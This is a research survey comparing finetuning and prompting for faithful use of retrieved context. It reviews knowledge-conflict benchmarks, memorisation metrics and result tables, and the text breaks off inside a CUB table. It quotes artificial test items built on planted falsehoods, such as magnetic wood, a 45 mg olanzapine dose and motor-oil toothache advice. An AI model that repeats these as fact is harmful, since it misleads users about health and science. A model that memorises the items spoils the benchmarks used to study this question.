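# Finetuning versus prompting for faithful use of context: gains on conflicting inputs, losses on clean ones

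## What faithful use of context means, and what each method changes

Language models often receive a document along with a question. A search assistant fetches web pages and places them before the user's query, and a company chatbot does the same with its manuals. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The supplied text is the context, and the model should answer from it. But the model can also recall much of what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. When the document and this knowledge disagree, the model may answer from memory instead of the document. A model uses its context faithfully when its answer follows the supplied text wherever that text is relevant to the question.

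Developers have two common ways to make a model more faithful. Finetuning trains the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, while prompting changes the input and leaves the weights alone. Either method can help on inputs where the document contradicts the model's memory, but it can also hurt performance on ordinary inputs where the two agree. How much that harm matters depends on how often real documents contradict the model's memory.

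### One question, four inputs

Take the question "What is the capital of Thailand?" and a model that answers "Bangkok" when nobody gives it a document.

| Input | Text supplied with the question | Faithful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Bangkok is the capital of Thailand." | Bangkok |
| Conflicting | "Chiang Mai is the capital of Thailand." | Chiang Mai |
| Irrelevant | "Thai cooks balance sour, sweet and salty flavours." | Bangkok, from memory (some researchers want "I don't know") |
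| No context | None | Bangkok, from memory |

On a clean input, the context and the model's trained knowledge lead to the same answer, so an observer cannot tell which one the model used. The table includes clean inputs because the model handles them correctly without intervention, and an intervention can cause it to get them wrong.

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) turns almost exactly this table into training targets. Write *q* for the question, *c* for the context, *M* for the original model and *M′* for the finetuned one. If *c* is relevant, *M′*(*c* + *q*) should be the answer that *c* supports, whether or not it is true. If *c* is irrelevant, *M′*(*c* + *q*) should equal *M*(*q*), the original model's answer with no document. This second target may be false. If the original model had learned that the capital is Phuket, the target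 for the cookery passage would be Phuket. The researchers chose this target because training the model to give the true answer when the passage did not contain it made the model more likely to ignore relevant passages too.

By their standard, a context is relevant only if it logically entails an answer. If the question is what Thailand's capital is, a history of Bangkok's temples that never says Bangkok is the capital is irrelevant, even though it is on topic. Retrieval systems often return such passages, which interfere with models more than unrelated passages do.

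Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the context is irrelevant to the question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, give a model the sentence that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, ask whether Gates founded Microsoft, and accept only "I don't know". Others want the model to answer from its training. Both positions seem defensible. A lawyer asking what a contract provides does not want a guess from the model's training, while someone whose web search returned irrelevant pages would probably still want an answer. Scores on irrelevant contexts from the two camps are not comparable, since one camp rewards the answer that the other penalises.

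The conflicts discussed so far have been between a context and a model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this *context-memory conflict* and distinguishes it from *inter-context* conflict, where supplied documents contradict each other, and *intra-memory* conflict, where a model gives different answers to rewordings of one question. If the context contains both the Bangkok and the Chiang Mai sentences, "follow the context" no longer determines an answer. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to reply "conflict" in such a case. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a text passage against facts from a structured database and requires the model to work out which source is right. Disagreement between documents also introduces biases unrelated to memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual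 Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found a consistent bias towards whichever evidence came earlier, and making a model rely more on its context has no obvious effect on that bias.

### Two ways to mark the same answer

Suppose the model reads the Chiang Mai sentence and answers "Chiang Mai". Whether that is right depends on who is marking.

FaithEval is a benchmark of about 4,900 problems in three tasks. In the unanswerable task, the passage lacks the needed fact and the credited answer is "unknown". In the inconsistent task, two documents disagree. Only the counterfactual task tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. In one example, a long passage presents made-up evidence that wood is magnetic, a multiple-choice question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the credited answer is that wood is magnetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these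 school science questions correctly with no passage, but gave the credited answer only 47.5% of the time with the false passage. People gave the credited answer 95% of the time on a subset. Ming and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure of faithfulness.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) alters facts in documents and scores models' answers by whether they are true. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, 30 mg with the correct document, and 45 mg with a document altered to give 45 mg. It followed the document both times, but ClashEval counts the first change as a correction and the second as an error. Across the cases where only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time. FaithEval would count those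 answers as correct, which would give GPT-4o a middling score.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) also treats the true answer as correct, and it shows the reversal even more plainly. Its "Verify" prompt instructs the model to check the passage and then treat it as the primary basis for its answer. On events from before the model's training cutoff, Verify raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted planted false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%. Lai and Huang report this as harm, but scoring the same outputs by the context's answer would show a gain of 32 points.

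Finetuning studies differ in the same way. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) scores answers against the truth even when the supplied documents support a wrong answer, so a model that learns to follow its documents looks less robust. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) counts the context's answer as correct and calls a model's tendency to give it context reliance. It also reports separately how often the model gives the remembered answer. Reporting both rates is more useful because readers can then apply either scoring rule.

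Each rule fits a different kind of request. In one test from *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026), the model is given the sentence "The capital of Peru is Arequipa". The correct answer is Arequipa if the model is told to answer from the context alone, and Lima if it is told to set the context aside and give the generally known capital. Similarly, FaithEval's prompt restricts the model to information in the context, whereas FutureBench's baseline prompt tells the model to give the answer it believes correct if the context conflicts with its own knowledge. Each benchmark is fair to a model that follows that benchmark's prompt, but it is misleading to compare scores across the two kinds of study as if both measured the same "faithfulness".

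### What finetuning changes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised finetuning uses inputs paired with desired outputs. For the conflicting input above, the input is the false sentence plus the question, and the desired output is "Chiang Mai". Training then lowers a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds that output:

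$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid c, q, a_{<t})$$

θ stands for the weights, *a*ₜ for the answer's token at position *t*, and *a*₍<ₜ₎ for the answer tokens before it. If the model gives the token "Chiang" a probability of 2%, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 at 90%. An optimiser computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this with the next batch of examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer tokens, so their models are trained to answer with the documents in context, not to write the documents.

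The formula doesn't include the reason "Chiang Mai" was the desired answer. Reading the passage properly lowers the loss, but a cruder habit that happens to fit the training examples might lower it too. Every later input, clean or conflicting, passes through the same changed weights. Training on counterfactual examples, in which the context is false and the matching false answer counts as correct, can therefore change a model's behaviour on questions that look nothing like those examples.

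Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many studies finetune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. For a weight matrix *W*₀ with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA leaves *W*₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* (*m* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *n*), with *r* much smaller than *m* or *n*. The layer then computes with *W*₀ + *BA*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 in total, or 256 times fewer. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method in *LoRA* (2021) cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

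*B* usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, the developer can add the product *BA* into *W*₀, and the finetuned model then takes no more compute to run than the original. LoRA can still change the model's behaviour on clean inputs, even though the original weights stay fixed during training, because the layer adds *BA* for every input, whether or not the input contains a conflict.

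### What prompting changes

Prompting leaves the model's parameters, θ, fixed and changes only the input in *p*(answer | input). A developer can add an instruction, demonstrations (worked examples placed before the real question), or both.

Zhou and colleagues tried several wordings. One appends "based on the given text" to the question. Another attributes the passage to a narrator and asks for his opinion: Bob said, "Chiang Mai is the capital of Thailand." What is the capital of Thailand in Bob's opinion? This changes the question rather than telling the model to follow the passage. "Chiang Mai" is now both the true answer and the one the context supports, so the two marking rules agree. The researchers also used up to 16 counterfactual demonstrations, each with a false passage, a question, and the answer that the passage supports. They chose these for each test question by similarity. Without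 the added text, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The two methods also incur costs at different times. Finetuning takes the most work at the start, when someone must assemble examples and run the training, and again whenever the developer moves to a new model, but it doesn't change the cost of each query. A prompt takes little work to write but lengthens every input for as long as the system runs. A one-line instruction adds little, but sixteen demonstrations of 200 tokens each would add 3,200 tokens to every query, or 3.2 billion over a million queries. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs both methods on the same models, rates finetuning as high in tuning cost and low in inference cost, and prompting as low in both. The low inference rating fits a short instruction better than a long set of demonstrations.

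Finetuning also requires access to the model's weights, or a vendor willing to train them for the customer, while anyone who can send the model text can prompt it.

### Building a conflict, and what conflicts leave out

Real documents that contradict a given model are hard to collect in bulk, so researchers make them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a method that CUB and Zhou and colleagues later used. It starts with a question, its answer, and a passage containing the answer, for instance from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Software finds the answer in the passage, labels it as a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces every mention with another entity. In the standard version, the replacement is of the same type and comes from the dataset's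 other answers. For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 is changed to say that it declared war on Taiwan, and Taiwan becomes the marked answer. The model in their example answered "Germany" to both versions.

Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. They then compute a memorization ratio,

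$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers that match the original entity and *p*ₛ the share that match the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time and the substitute 60% of the time has a ratio of 0.25. The other 20% of its answers, which match neither, drop out of the calculation. So a low ratio does not by itself mean that the model reads well.

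The swaps are also imperfect. When human graders looked for the answer in the altered passages, they agreed with the marked one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals. Goyal and colleagues point out that the software misses some mentions. If "Germany" remains in the next sentence, a model that answers "Germany" may not have ignored its context. They instead built biographies of 500 real people with a common structure, so that simple code could make the substitutions reliably. Other tests use a whole false passage written by a language model. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) gives examples of both a single sentence making Beijing the capital of France and a fluent paragraph on Beijing as the heart of French culture. It predicts that models will keep to the true answer less often when given the paragraph.

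However well the swaps are made, a test consisting only of conflicts can't distinguish a model that follows the passage from one that has learned to avoid the answer it remembers. The remembered answer is wrong in every item, so a finetuned model that rejects it and picks some other name from the passage could score perfectly. Given the clean sentence about Bangkok, the same model would reject the right answer. The way the questions are selected makes this failure harder to notice, because the original model answered all of them correctly before the swap, and nobody learns how the finetuned model handles the original passages unless someone runs them again. Wu and colleagues note the opposite problem under the other marking rule, where a model can excel at rejecting wrong documents by ignoring all documents.

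CUB avoids the problem by testing clean, conflicting and irrelevant contexts separately. A model scores on clean and conflicting contexts by giving the context's answer, and on irrelevant contexts by repeating the answer it gave without context.

Prompts have caused losses that such a test can catch. When Ming and colleagues added their instruction to answer "conflict" if the documents disagree, average accuracy on normal contexts fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. The Verify prompt caused a much larger loss. It pushed GPT-5.1 towards the context's answer on false passages, but it also cut the model's accuracy on true passages about the same events from 92.3% to 62.5%. Lai and Huang found that almost all of the lost answers became abstentions, even though the passage contained the correct answer.

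## Experiments with prompts alone

The prompts that reduced accuracy on clean passages all gave the model an additional task, such as looking for disagreement between documents or checking the passage before using it. Prompts that only direct the model to its passage have done better. In the study that introduced several of them, they eliminated most of the answers that the model gave from memory, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

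### Bob's opinion

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Unlike CUB, they compared prompts only with each other, not with finetuning. They used Longpre and colleagues' entity swaps on Natural Questions and kept the questions the model could answer without a passage, 2,773 of them for GPT-3.5.

Their base prompt is the passage followed by the question. They compared it with three alternatives: the "based on the given text" wording, the opinion-based prompt, which asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion", and a prompt that starts with an explicit instruction, such as "read the given information and answer the corresponding question". A language model proposed candidate instructions, and the researchers used the one that scored best on held-out examples. They also combined the opinion-based prompt with the instruction.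 They ran every prompt without demonstrations, with up to 16 factual ones, and with up to 16 counterfactual ones. The table gives memorization ratios in percent, where lower means more faithful.

| Demonstrations | Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base | 35.2 | 44.6 |
| None | Bob + instruction | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Factual | Base | 53.3 | 41.1 |
| Factual | Bob + instruction | 29.3 | 27.5 |
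| Counterfactual | Base | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Counterfactual | Bob + instruction | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Changing only the prompt's wording lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 35.2% to 9.1%. Adding just the instruction "based on the given text" lowered it to 16.6%, and using Bob as the narrator without that instruction lowered it to 11.0%. In one altered passage, a performer called Bosco headlines the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" with the base prompt and "Bosco" with Bob as the narrator.

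Zhou and colleagues reason that people answer factual questions from memory but have to listen before they can report someone else's view. Their prompt both attributes the passage to Bob and asks about Bob, and the attribution alone probably has little effect. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open-weight models false statements in 19 styles and then asked ordinary questions about the facts. Reports of belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive styles, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most. So a developer who attributes the passage to a narrator but leaves the question unchanged may well make the model less likely to follow the passage.

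To check for harm on clean inputs, Zhou and colleagues ran the same questions with the original passages. The share of GPT-3.5's answers that contained the right entity fell from 92.1% with the base prompt to 90.5% with Bob and the instruction. With counterfactual demonstrations, it stayed around 93% for every prompt wording. This is the study's best evidence that a prompt can make a model more faithful with little loss on clean inputs. But the model already knew the answer to every question, so the test could easily miss a loss on clean inputs where the model needs the passage.

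A second test did find a loss, in the weaker model, Llama 2. It used 113 multiple-choice news questions with "I don't know" as an option, each paired with retrieved documents that might or might not contain the answer. Without demonstrations, Bob and the instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 30.6% to 87.8%, and the model still got every answerable question right. With three demonstrations in the prompt, the same change of wording raised Llama 2's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered it on answerable ones from 56.5% to 43.5%. Adding the demonstrations to the base prompt had already lowered Llama 2's accuracy on answerable questions by more, from 88.7% to 56.5%.

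Abstention is also the reason researchers still use the Bob prompt. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) includes it among the system prompts in a test of chatbots that answer questions about Singapore government policy, where a guess from memory could mislead someone about a visa or a pension.

### What a false example teaches

Oddly, the table shows that factual demonstrations, sixteen correct examples of reading a passage and answering from it, made GPT-3.5 answer from memory more often. The ratio rose from 35.2% to 53.3%. For Llama 2, the ratio fell slightly with the base prompt and rose with every other wording.

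A factual demonstration is a clean input with its answer attached, so it does not show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. If the passage and the answer both say "Bangkok", either source is equally plausible, but if both say "Chiang Mai", the answer must have come from the passage.

A simplified calculation makes the difference concrete. Treat the model as weighing two accounts of its task, *read* and *recall*, and updating on demonstrations *D*, each with a context *c*, a question *q* and an answer *a*:

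$$\frac{P(\text{read}\mid D)}{P(\text{recall}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{read})}{P(\text{recall})}\prod_{i}\frac{P(a_i\mid c_i,q_i,\text{read})}{P(a_i\mid q_i,\text{recall})}$$

Suppose reading gives the counterfactual answer a probability of 0.9 and recall gives it 0.01. One counterfactual demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of reading by 90. A factual demonstration barely changes the odds, because both probabilities are high, and it can even lower them. If recall gives the factual answers a probability of 0.95 and reading gives them 0.9, sixteen demonstrations cut the odds of reading by more than half.

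Nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 makes this calculation, but Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the harm. Natural Questions consists mostly of world facts, so a model can treat its examples as questions to answer without the passage. Their relation extraction results fit this explanation too. Identifying how two entities in a sentence are related depends more on the sentence, and factual demonstrations helped both models on this task with the base prompt. Counterfactual demonstrations helped more, lowering Llama 2's memorization ratio from 81.6% to 16.2%, while factual ones lowered it only to 69.4%.

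Counterfactual demonstrations could also teach a model to avoid the answer it remembers instead of reading the passage, which would make it fail on the original passages. With the base prompt, 93.6% of GPT-3.5's answers on the original passages contained the right entity after counterfactual demonstrations, and 93.2% did after factual ones, so this model, at least, seems to have learned to read the passage. The researchers did not try counterfactual demonstrations on the news questions with irrelevant documents, so their effect there is unknown.

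### The same prompts on newer models

Later tests showed much smaller gains. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the Bob prompt with an instruction on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using three datasets with conflicting passages and one in which some passages are irrelevant. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points. The largest gain was 7.9 points, and in one case accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The phrase "based on the given text" raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average but lowered it by five points for Llama 3.1 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning.

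Part of the reason is that a model steered away from its memory does not always pick the right answer from the passage. Zhang and colleagues sorted Llama 3.1's mistakes on MuSiQue and SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, into those where it answered from memory and those where it took a wrong answer from the passage. Bob with an instruction cut the first kind by an average of 6.0 points but added 2.8 points of the second, so misreadings offset almost half of the apparent gain in faithfulness. The memorization ratio would not show most of these errors.

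On clean passages, the change in accuracy depended on the prompt's wording. With the Bob prompt plus an instruction, Llama 3.1 went from 84% to 83% on MuSiQue and from 95.2% to 96% on SQuAD. Adding "based on the given text" lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points on MuSiQue and 1 point on SQuAD. A role-play prompt from another group lowered it much more, from 84% to 38.3% on MuSiQue, where the model often refused to answer, and from 95.2% to 81.4% on SQuAD. But on FaithEval's false passages, the role-play prompt gave Mistral its best result of any prompt, 73.2% against 61.9% with no special wording, so someone who tuned a prompt on Mistral and FaithEval alone would have chosen it.

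Prompting has even less room to improve the largest commercial models, at least on short conflicts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before a question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and gave no instruction about which source to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models in the study resisted more on better-known subjects.

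The way the tests were built may partly explain why models in 2023 resisted following the context until prompts were improved. The Super Bowl passage with Bosco swapped in still mentions "Joanne", a Lady Gaga album, which gives a careful reader grounds to doubt the swap. Jeripity Venkata attributes the high rates of memorised answers in entity-swapping studies to such leftovers. A direct comparison in *Rewired or Gated?* (September 2026) supports this idea. Instruction-tuned models followed a terse false substitution less often than base models did, but both kinds followed a coherent false passage 88% to 100% of the time. Coherence cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the models accepted nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, which came with no supporting evidence.

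*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that current models adopt the context's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, and that GPT and Claude answer from memory most often. A prompt could still increase reliance on context in datasets like FaithEval, but it has limits even there, since prompting did not stop the decline in context reliance that Goyal and colleagues observed during instruction tuning.

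### When the user wants the model's own knowledge

Everything so far assumes that a model should follow the context when it conflicts with what the model believes. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied whether the model should do so while holding the conflict constant. To establish what each model believed, they asked about each answer in several wordings and kept only the questions where the model accepted one answer and rejected the alternative every time. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model, a plausible passage that disagreed, and an implausible one that disagreed.

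One question is about the main occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India. A model might believe it is fishing but receive a passage about residents who work in IT, medicine and trading. In the context-only task, the prompt tells the model to answer strictly from the passage, so the right answer is IT, medicine and trading. In the memory-only task, the prompt tells it to "ignore everything given to you" and answer from its own belief, so the right answer is fishing. In other tasks, the model must copy a sentence, or give both answers and point out that they conflict.

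The researchers then made the disagreeing passage more persuasive by adding a rationale. For Kodimunai, the added text explains that rising education levels and nearby cities have drawn residents into professional work. The rationale is part of the input, and the model was not asked to write one. The table gives accuracy in percent with the plausible disagreeing passage, before and after the rationale was added.

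| Model | Context-only task | Memory-only task |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 → 42.2 | 18.4 → 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 → 47.2 | 11.9 → 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 → 20.2 | 31.6 → 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 → 57.4 | 48.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 25.7 → 4.1 |

Four of the five models gained on the context-only task, and all five lost on the memory-only task. In every model except Mistral, the loss was larger than any gain. These losses differ from losses on clean inputs because the passage contradicts the model's memory in both tasks, and the tasks differ in which answer the user wants.

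Rationales also make a passage longer, so Sun and colleagues ran a control in which they repeated the plain passage until it was about as long. Repetition helped on the context-only task at least as much as a rationale did. Its effect on memory-only tasks is less clear. According to the abstract, restating the context harms tasks that need memory, as rationales do, but according to the results section, the models improved on context-only tasks "without being overly distracted" on memory-only ones. The results section's description is closer to the experiment. If it is right, pasting the passage in twice is an easy way to raise context reliance, though it lengthens every input.

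Telling the model when to disregard its context is a poor way to avoid the loss on clean inputs. In the revised version of *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on the memory-only task when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when a plausible passage disagreed, although the prompt told it to ignore the passage in both cases. It scored 71.8% when the conflicting passage was implausible. Jeripity Venkata also found that instructions to use the context worked better than instructions to rely on memory. The five models followed the document nearly 100% of the time when told to use only the document, but when told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

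More forceful wording does not reliably help either. Sun and colleagues compared a prompt that said "Try to answer based on", a neutral version, and a strong version that said "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over tasks and passages, Mistral-7B rose from 46.5% with the neutral version to 49.5% with the strong one, while OLMo2-7B fell from 44.5% to 30.8%.

The asymmetry matters most for a system that cannot tell in advance whether its documents are good. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that methods that always follow the context collapse when the context is wrong, while those that always rely on memory gain nothing from correct context. A prompt is at least easy to change between queries, if an earlier step in the system can identify the kind of query.

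### When the answer's format moves the score

Zhou and colleagues scored each answer on whether it contained the right entity and whether it matched that entity exactly. On the original passages, presenting the text as Bob's statement and adding the instruction slightly lowered the share of answers containing the right entity, but raised exact matches from 11.1% to 57.2%. Since GPT-3.5 found slightly fewer right answers, the rise in exact matches probably came from replying with only a name instead of a sentence. Reporting only exact matches would have made this look like a large gain on clean inputs.

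When answers are scored by containment, a reply that names both Bosco and Lady Gaga counts as a remembered answer and as a faithful one, so a prompt that leads the model to write longer replies can raise both rates.

Canedo (2026) encountered a worse version of the problem in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*. The context is a set of facts from a knowledge graph, each stating how one entity relates to another. A strict prompt tells the model to answer using only these facts, begin with "Answer:", and list its evidence. A permissive prompt lets the model add its own knowledge and reply in any form. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions, and software scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one.

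In the first analysis, the strict instruction lowered accuracy by 0.045 when the facts were correct, a statistically significant loss. But the scoring program looked for a line beginning with "Answer:" and read the free text if it found none. This fallback recovered answers from 76 replies, all from the permissive prompt. When all the replies were rescored without the fallback, the strict instruction raised accuracy by 0.039, which was also significant. Canedo concludes that the experiment cannot measure this effect, and more data would not help.

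The same project had earlier drawn a wrong conclusion from an unfair baseline. Its strict prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts. When no facts were supplied, this instruction cut their score from 0.299 to 0.035 because they obeyed it and stopped answering from memory. Canedo first compared the strict prompt with facts against a looser prompt without them, and context seemed to lower the score by 0.338 on questions that required four linked facts. With the strict prompt in both conditions, context raised the score on those questions by 0.147. There were only twelve such questions, too few to establish a benefit, but the apparent harm had disappeared and Canedo retracted the finding. Context clearly helped on questions with up to three linked facts.

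Using a language model as the judge avoids the brittle parsing, but the judge can also follow its own knowledge over its context. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark free-text answers against a reference and told it to assume the reference was correct. On 50 examples, its agreement with human markers was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil, and the reference answer to whether it can be treated at home was "Yes". The model being tested agreed and repeated the advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, despite the instruction to trust the reference.

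Canedo proposes requesting the same output format under both prompts, checking on separate examples that the scorer is equally accurate on every format, and varying the restriction and the evidence list independently. Comparisons with finetuning need the same care, because training on short answers teaches a model to give short answers, which would raise its exact-match score even if it used the context no better.

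## A benchmark that runs both methods on the same models

The studies in the previous section compared prompts only with other prompts, so they cannot show whether finetuning would have done better. CUB applies both methods to the same models and scores them on the same questions. Hagström and colleagues found no method that was best in every setting. On clean inputs (unaltered Wikipedia passages), finetuning lowered the scores of all three instruction-tuned models they trained, by 10 to 19 points, and raised the scores of all five base models. Changing the prompt lowered these eight models' scores by at most two points.

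The eight models are GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, which are older base models, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Hagström and colleagues also prompted Cohere's Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model built for retrieval, but did not finetune it. They later added OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, also with prompts only, and covered all 11 models at the ACL conference in July 2026. The scores of the first nine stayed the same.

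### Three datasets and one score

CounterFact consists of unfinished sentences, each with a one-sentence context. For "The White Stripes originated in", the clean context names Detroit, the conflicting one names Bristol, and the irrelevant one is about the origin of a Japanese comic. About 80% of the facts are about capitals. The researchers chose facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorised, and the other ten models completed between 72% and 98% of the sentences correctly without a context. So for those ten models, some of the "conflicting" contexts don't contradict a memorised fact.

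The NQ passages average 1,810 characters, compared with 46 for CounterFact. To make conflicts, the researchers replaced the answer in the passage, as Longpre and colleagues did, but they drew new dates at random and had a language model suggest the other replacements. Picking another entity of the same type had worked poorly, since "2024" and "last year" may both count as times but aren't interchangeable. In one altered passage, the Lupus Foundation of America was founded in 1967 instead of 1977. The researchers inspected 200 of these conflicts and judged 90% adequate.

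Each irrelevant context is another paragraph from the same Wikipedia page, the one a ranking model scored as closest to the question. These paragraphs are realistic distractors, but some contain the answer. For 14% of these contexts, at least five of the nine models tested at the time switched to the correct answer when given the paragraph.

CUB keeps NQ questions whether or not a model knows the answer, unlike Zhou and colleagues' test of clean passages, so it can detect a loss on passages the model needs to answer the question.

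The third dataset, DRUID, pairs real claims with evidence from the web, and the model must answer "True", "False" or "None".

All three datasets use a score called binary context utilisation (BCU), which compares only the first token of each answer. A model scores if it gives the context's answer or, when the context is irrelevant, if it gives the same answer as it does with no context. A finetuned model's no-context answer comes from the finetuned weights, so its score on irrelevant contexts measures whether its answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. The tables below give averages in percent.

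Scoring one token takes little compute but can misgrade answers. If the passage says "New York City", this method marks "New Jersey" correct and "In New York City" wrong.

### How the researchers set up each method

The finetuning adapts the method of Li and colleagues and uses LoRA. Its examples come from SQuAD 2.0 (40%) and TriviaQA (30%), which are question-answering datasets; AVeriTeC (15%), a fact-checking dataset; and DynamicQA (15%), which supplies sentences to complete. The first three datasets use the same mix of contexts, and DynamicQA uses a different one. Weighting each mix by its dataset's share, I calculate that about 63% of the training examples have a relevant, unaltered context, 22% an irrelevant one, 9% none, and only 6% a counterfactual one.

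The counterfactual training examples all come from DynamicQA, so the models were trained on conflicts in the same kind of task as CounterFact, but not in question-answering passages like those in NQ. The examples with irrelevant or empty contexts use questions that the model had already answered correctly from memory, and the training target is that same answer.

They wrote about 12 candidate prompts per dataset, half by hand and half with language models, mostly ChatGPT. For each model and dataset, they chose the prompt with the highest average score over the three context types on 198 validation examples.

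This arrangement favours prompting. The researchers fitted a separate prompt to each test, whereas the finetuned models had to handle all three tests without training on any of them. The researchers could also keep the default prompt if no new prompt did better on the validation examples, but they had no equivalent way to reject a finetuned model that did worse than the original.

### Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

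| Dataset | Context | Default | Finetuned | Chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Clean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CounterFact | Conflicting | 25.9 | 62.3 | 98.6 |
| CounterFact | Irrelevant | 84.5 | 81.0 | 35.3 |
| NQ | Clean | 76.2 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| NQ | Conflicting | 65.0 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| NQ | Irrelevant | 31.0 | 48.1 | 29.1 |

On CounterFact, both methods made the model follow false facts in the context far more often, and neither hurt performance on clean inputs. But the clean inputs are a very easy test, because the model completes 94% of the sentences correctly with no context, and the context states the answer in a few words.

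On NQ, which is harder, finetuning lost 16.6 points on clean passages. With about 1,650 passages, the standard error is roughly one point, so chance does not explain the loss. The prompt's loss of 0.4 points is well within the noise.

Within NQ, finetuning lowered the score even on conflicting passages, by 12.3 points, and improved only the score on irrelevant ones. The first dataset's gain and the second one's loss are therefore not enough to conclude that finetuning improves faithfulness at the expense of accuracy.

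The prompt also made the model much worse on irrelevant CounterFact contexts, where its score fell from 84.5 to 35.3. Its accuracy on the same inputs fell from 85.4% to 37.5%, so it was mostly abandoning correct answers. The prompt could still be selected because the selection rule weights the three context types equally, and the gain on conflicts was larger than this loss. With that equal weighting, finetuning scores slightly higher than prompting on CounterFact, at 81.1 to 78.0.

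The 98.6 on CounterFact and the 75.8 on NQ also come from different prompts, the first written by ChatGPT and the second by hand. CUB does not test whether any single prompt both gains 73 points on conflicts and loses almost nothing on clean Wikipedia passages.

### Base models gain where instruction-tuned models lose

The table gives NQ scores for all six Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Clean: default | Clean: finetuned | Clean: chosen prompt | Conflicting: default | Conflicting: finetuned | Conflicting: chosen prompt |
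|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 44.0 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 41.1 | 61.9 | 57.5 |
| 1.5B instruct | 70.1 | 51.0 | 68.1 | 62.8 | 45.6 | 60.5 |
| 7B base | 71.7 | 76.7 | 74.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| 7B instruct | 76.2 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 65.0 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
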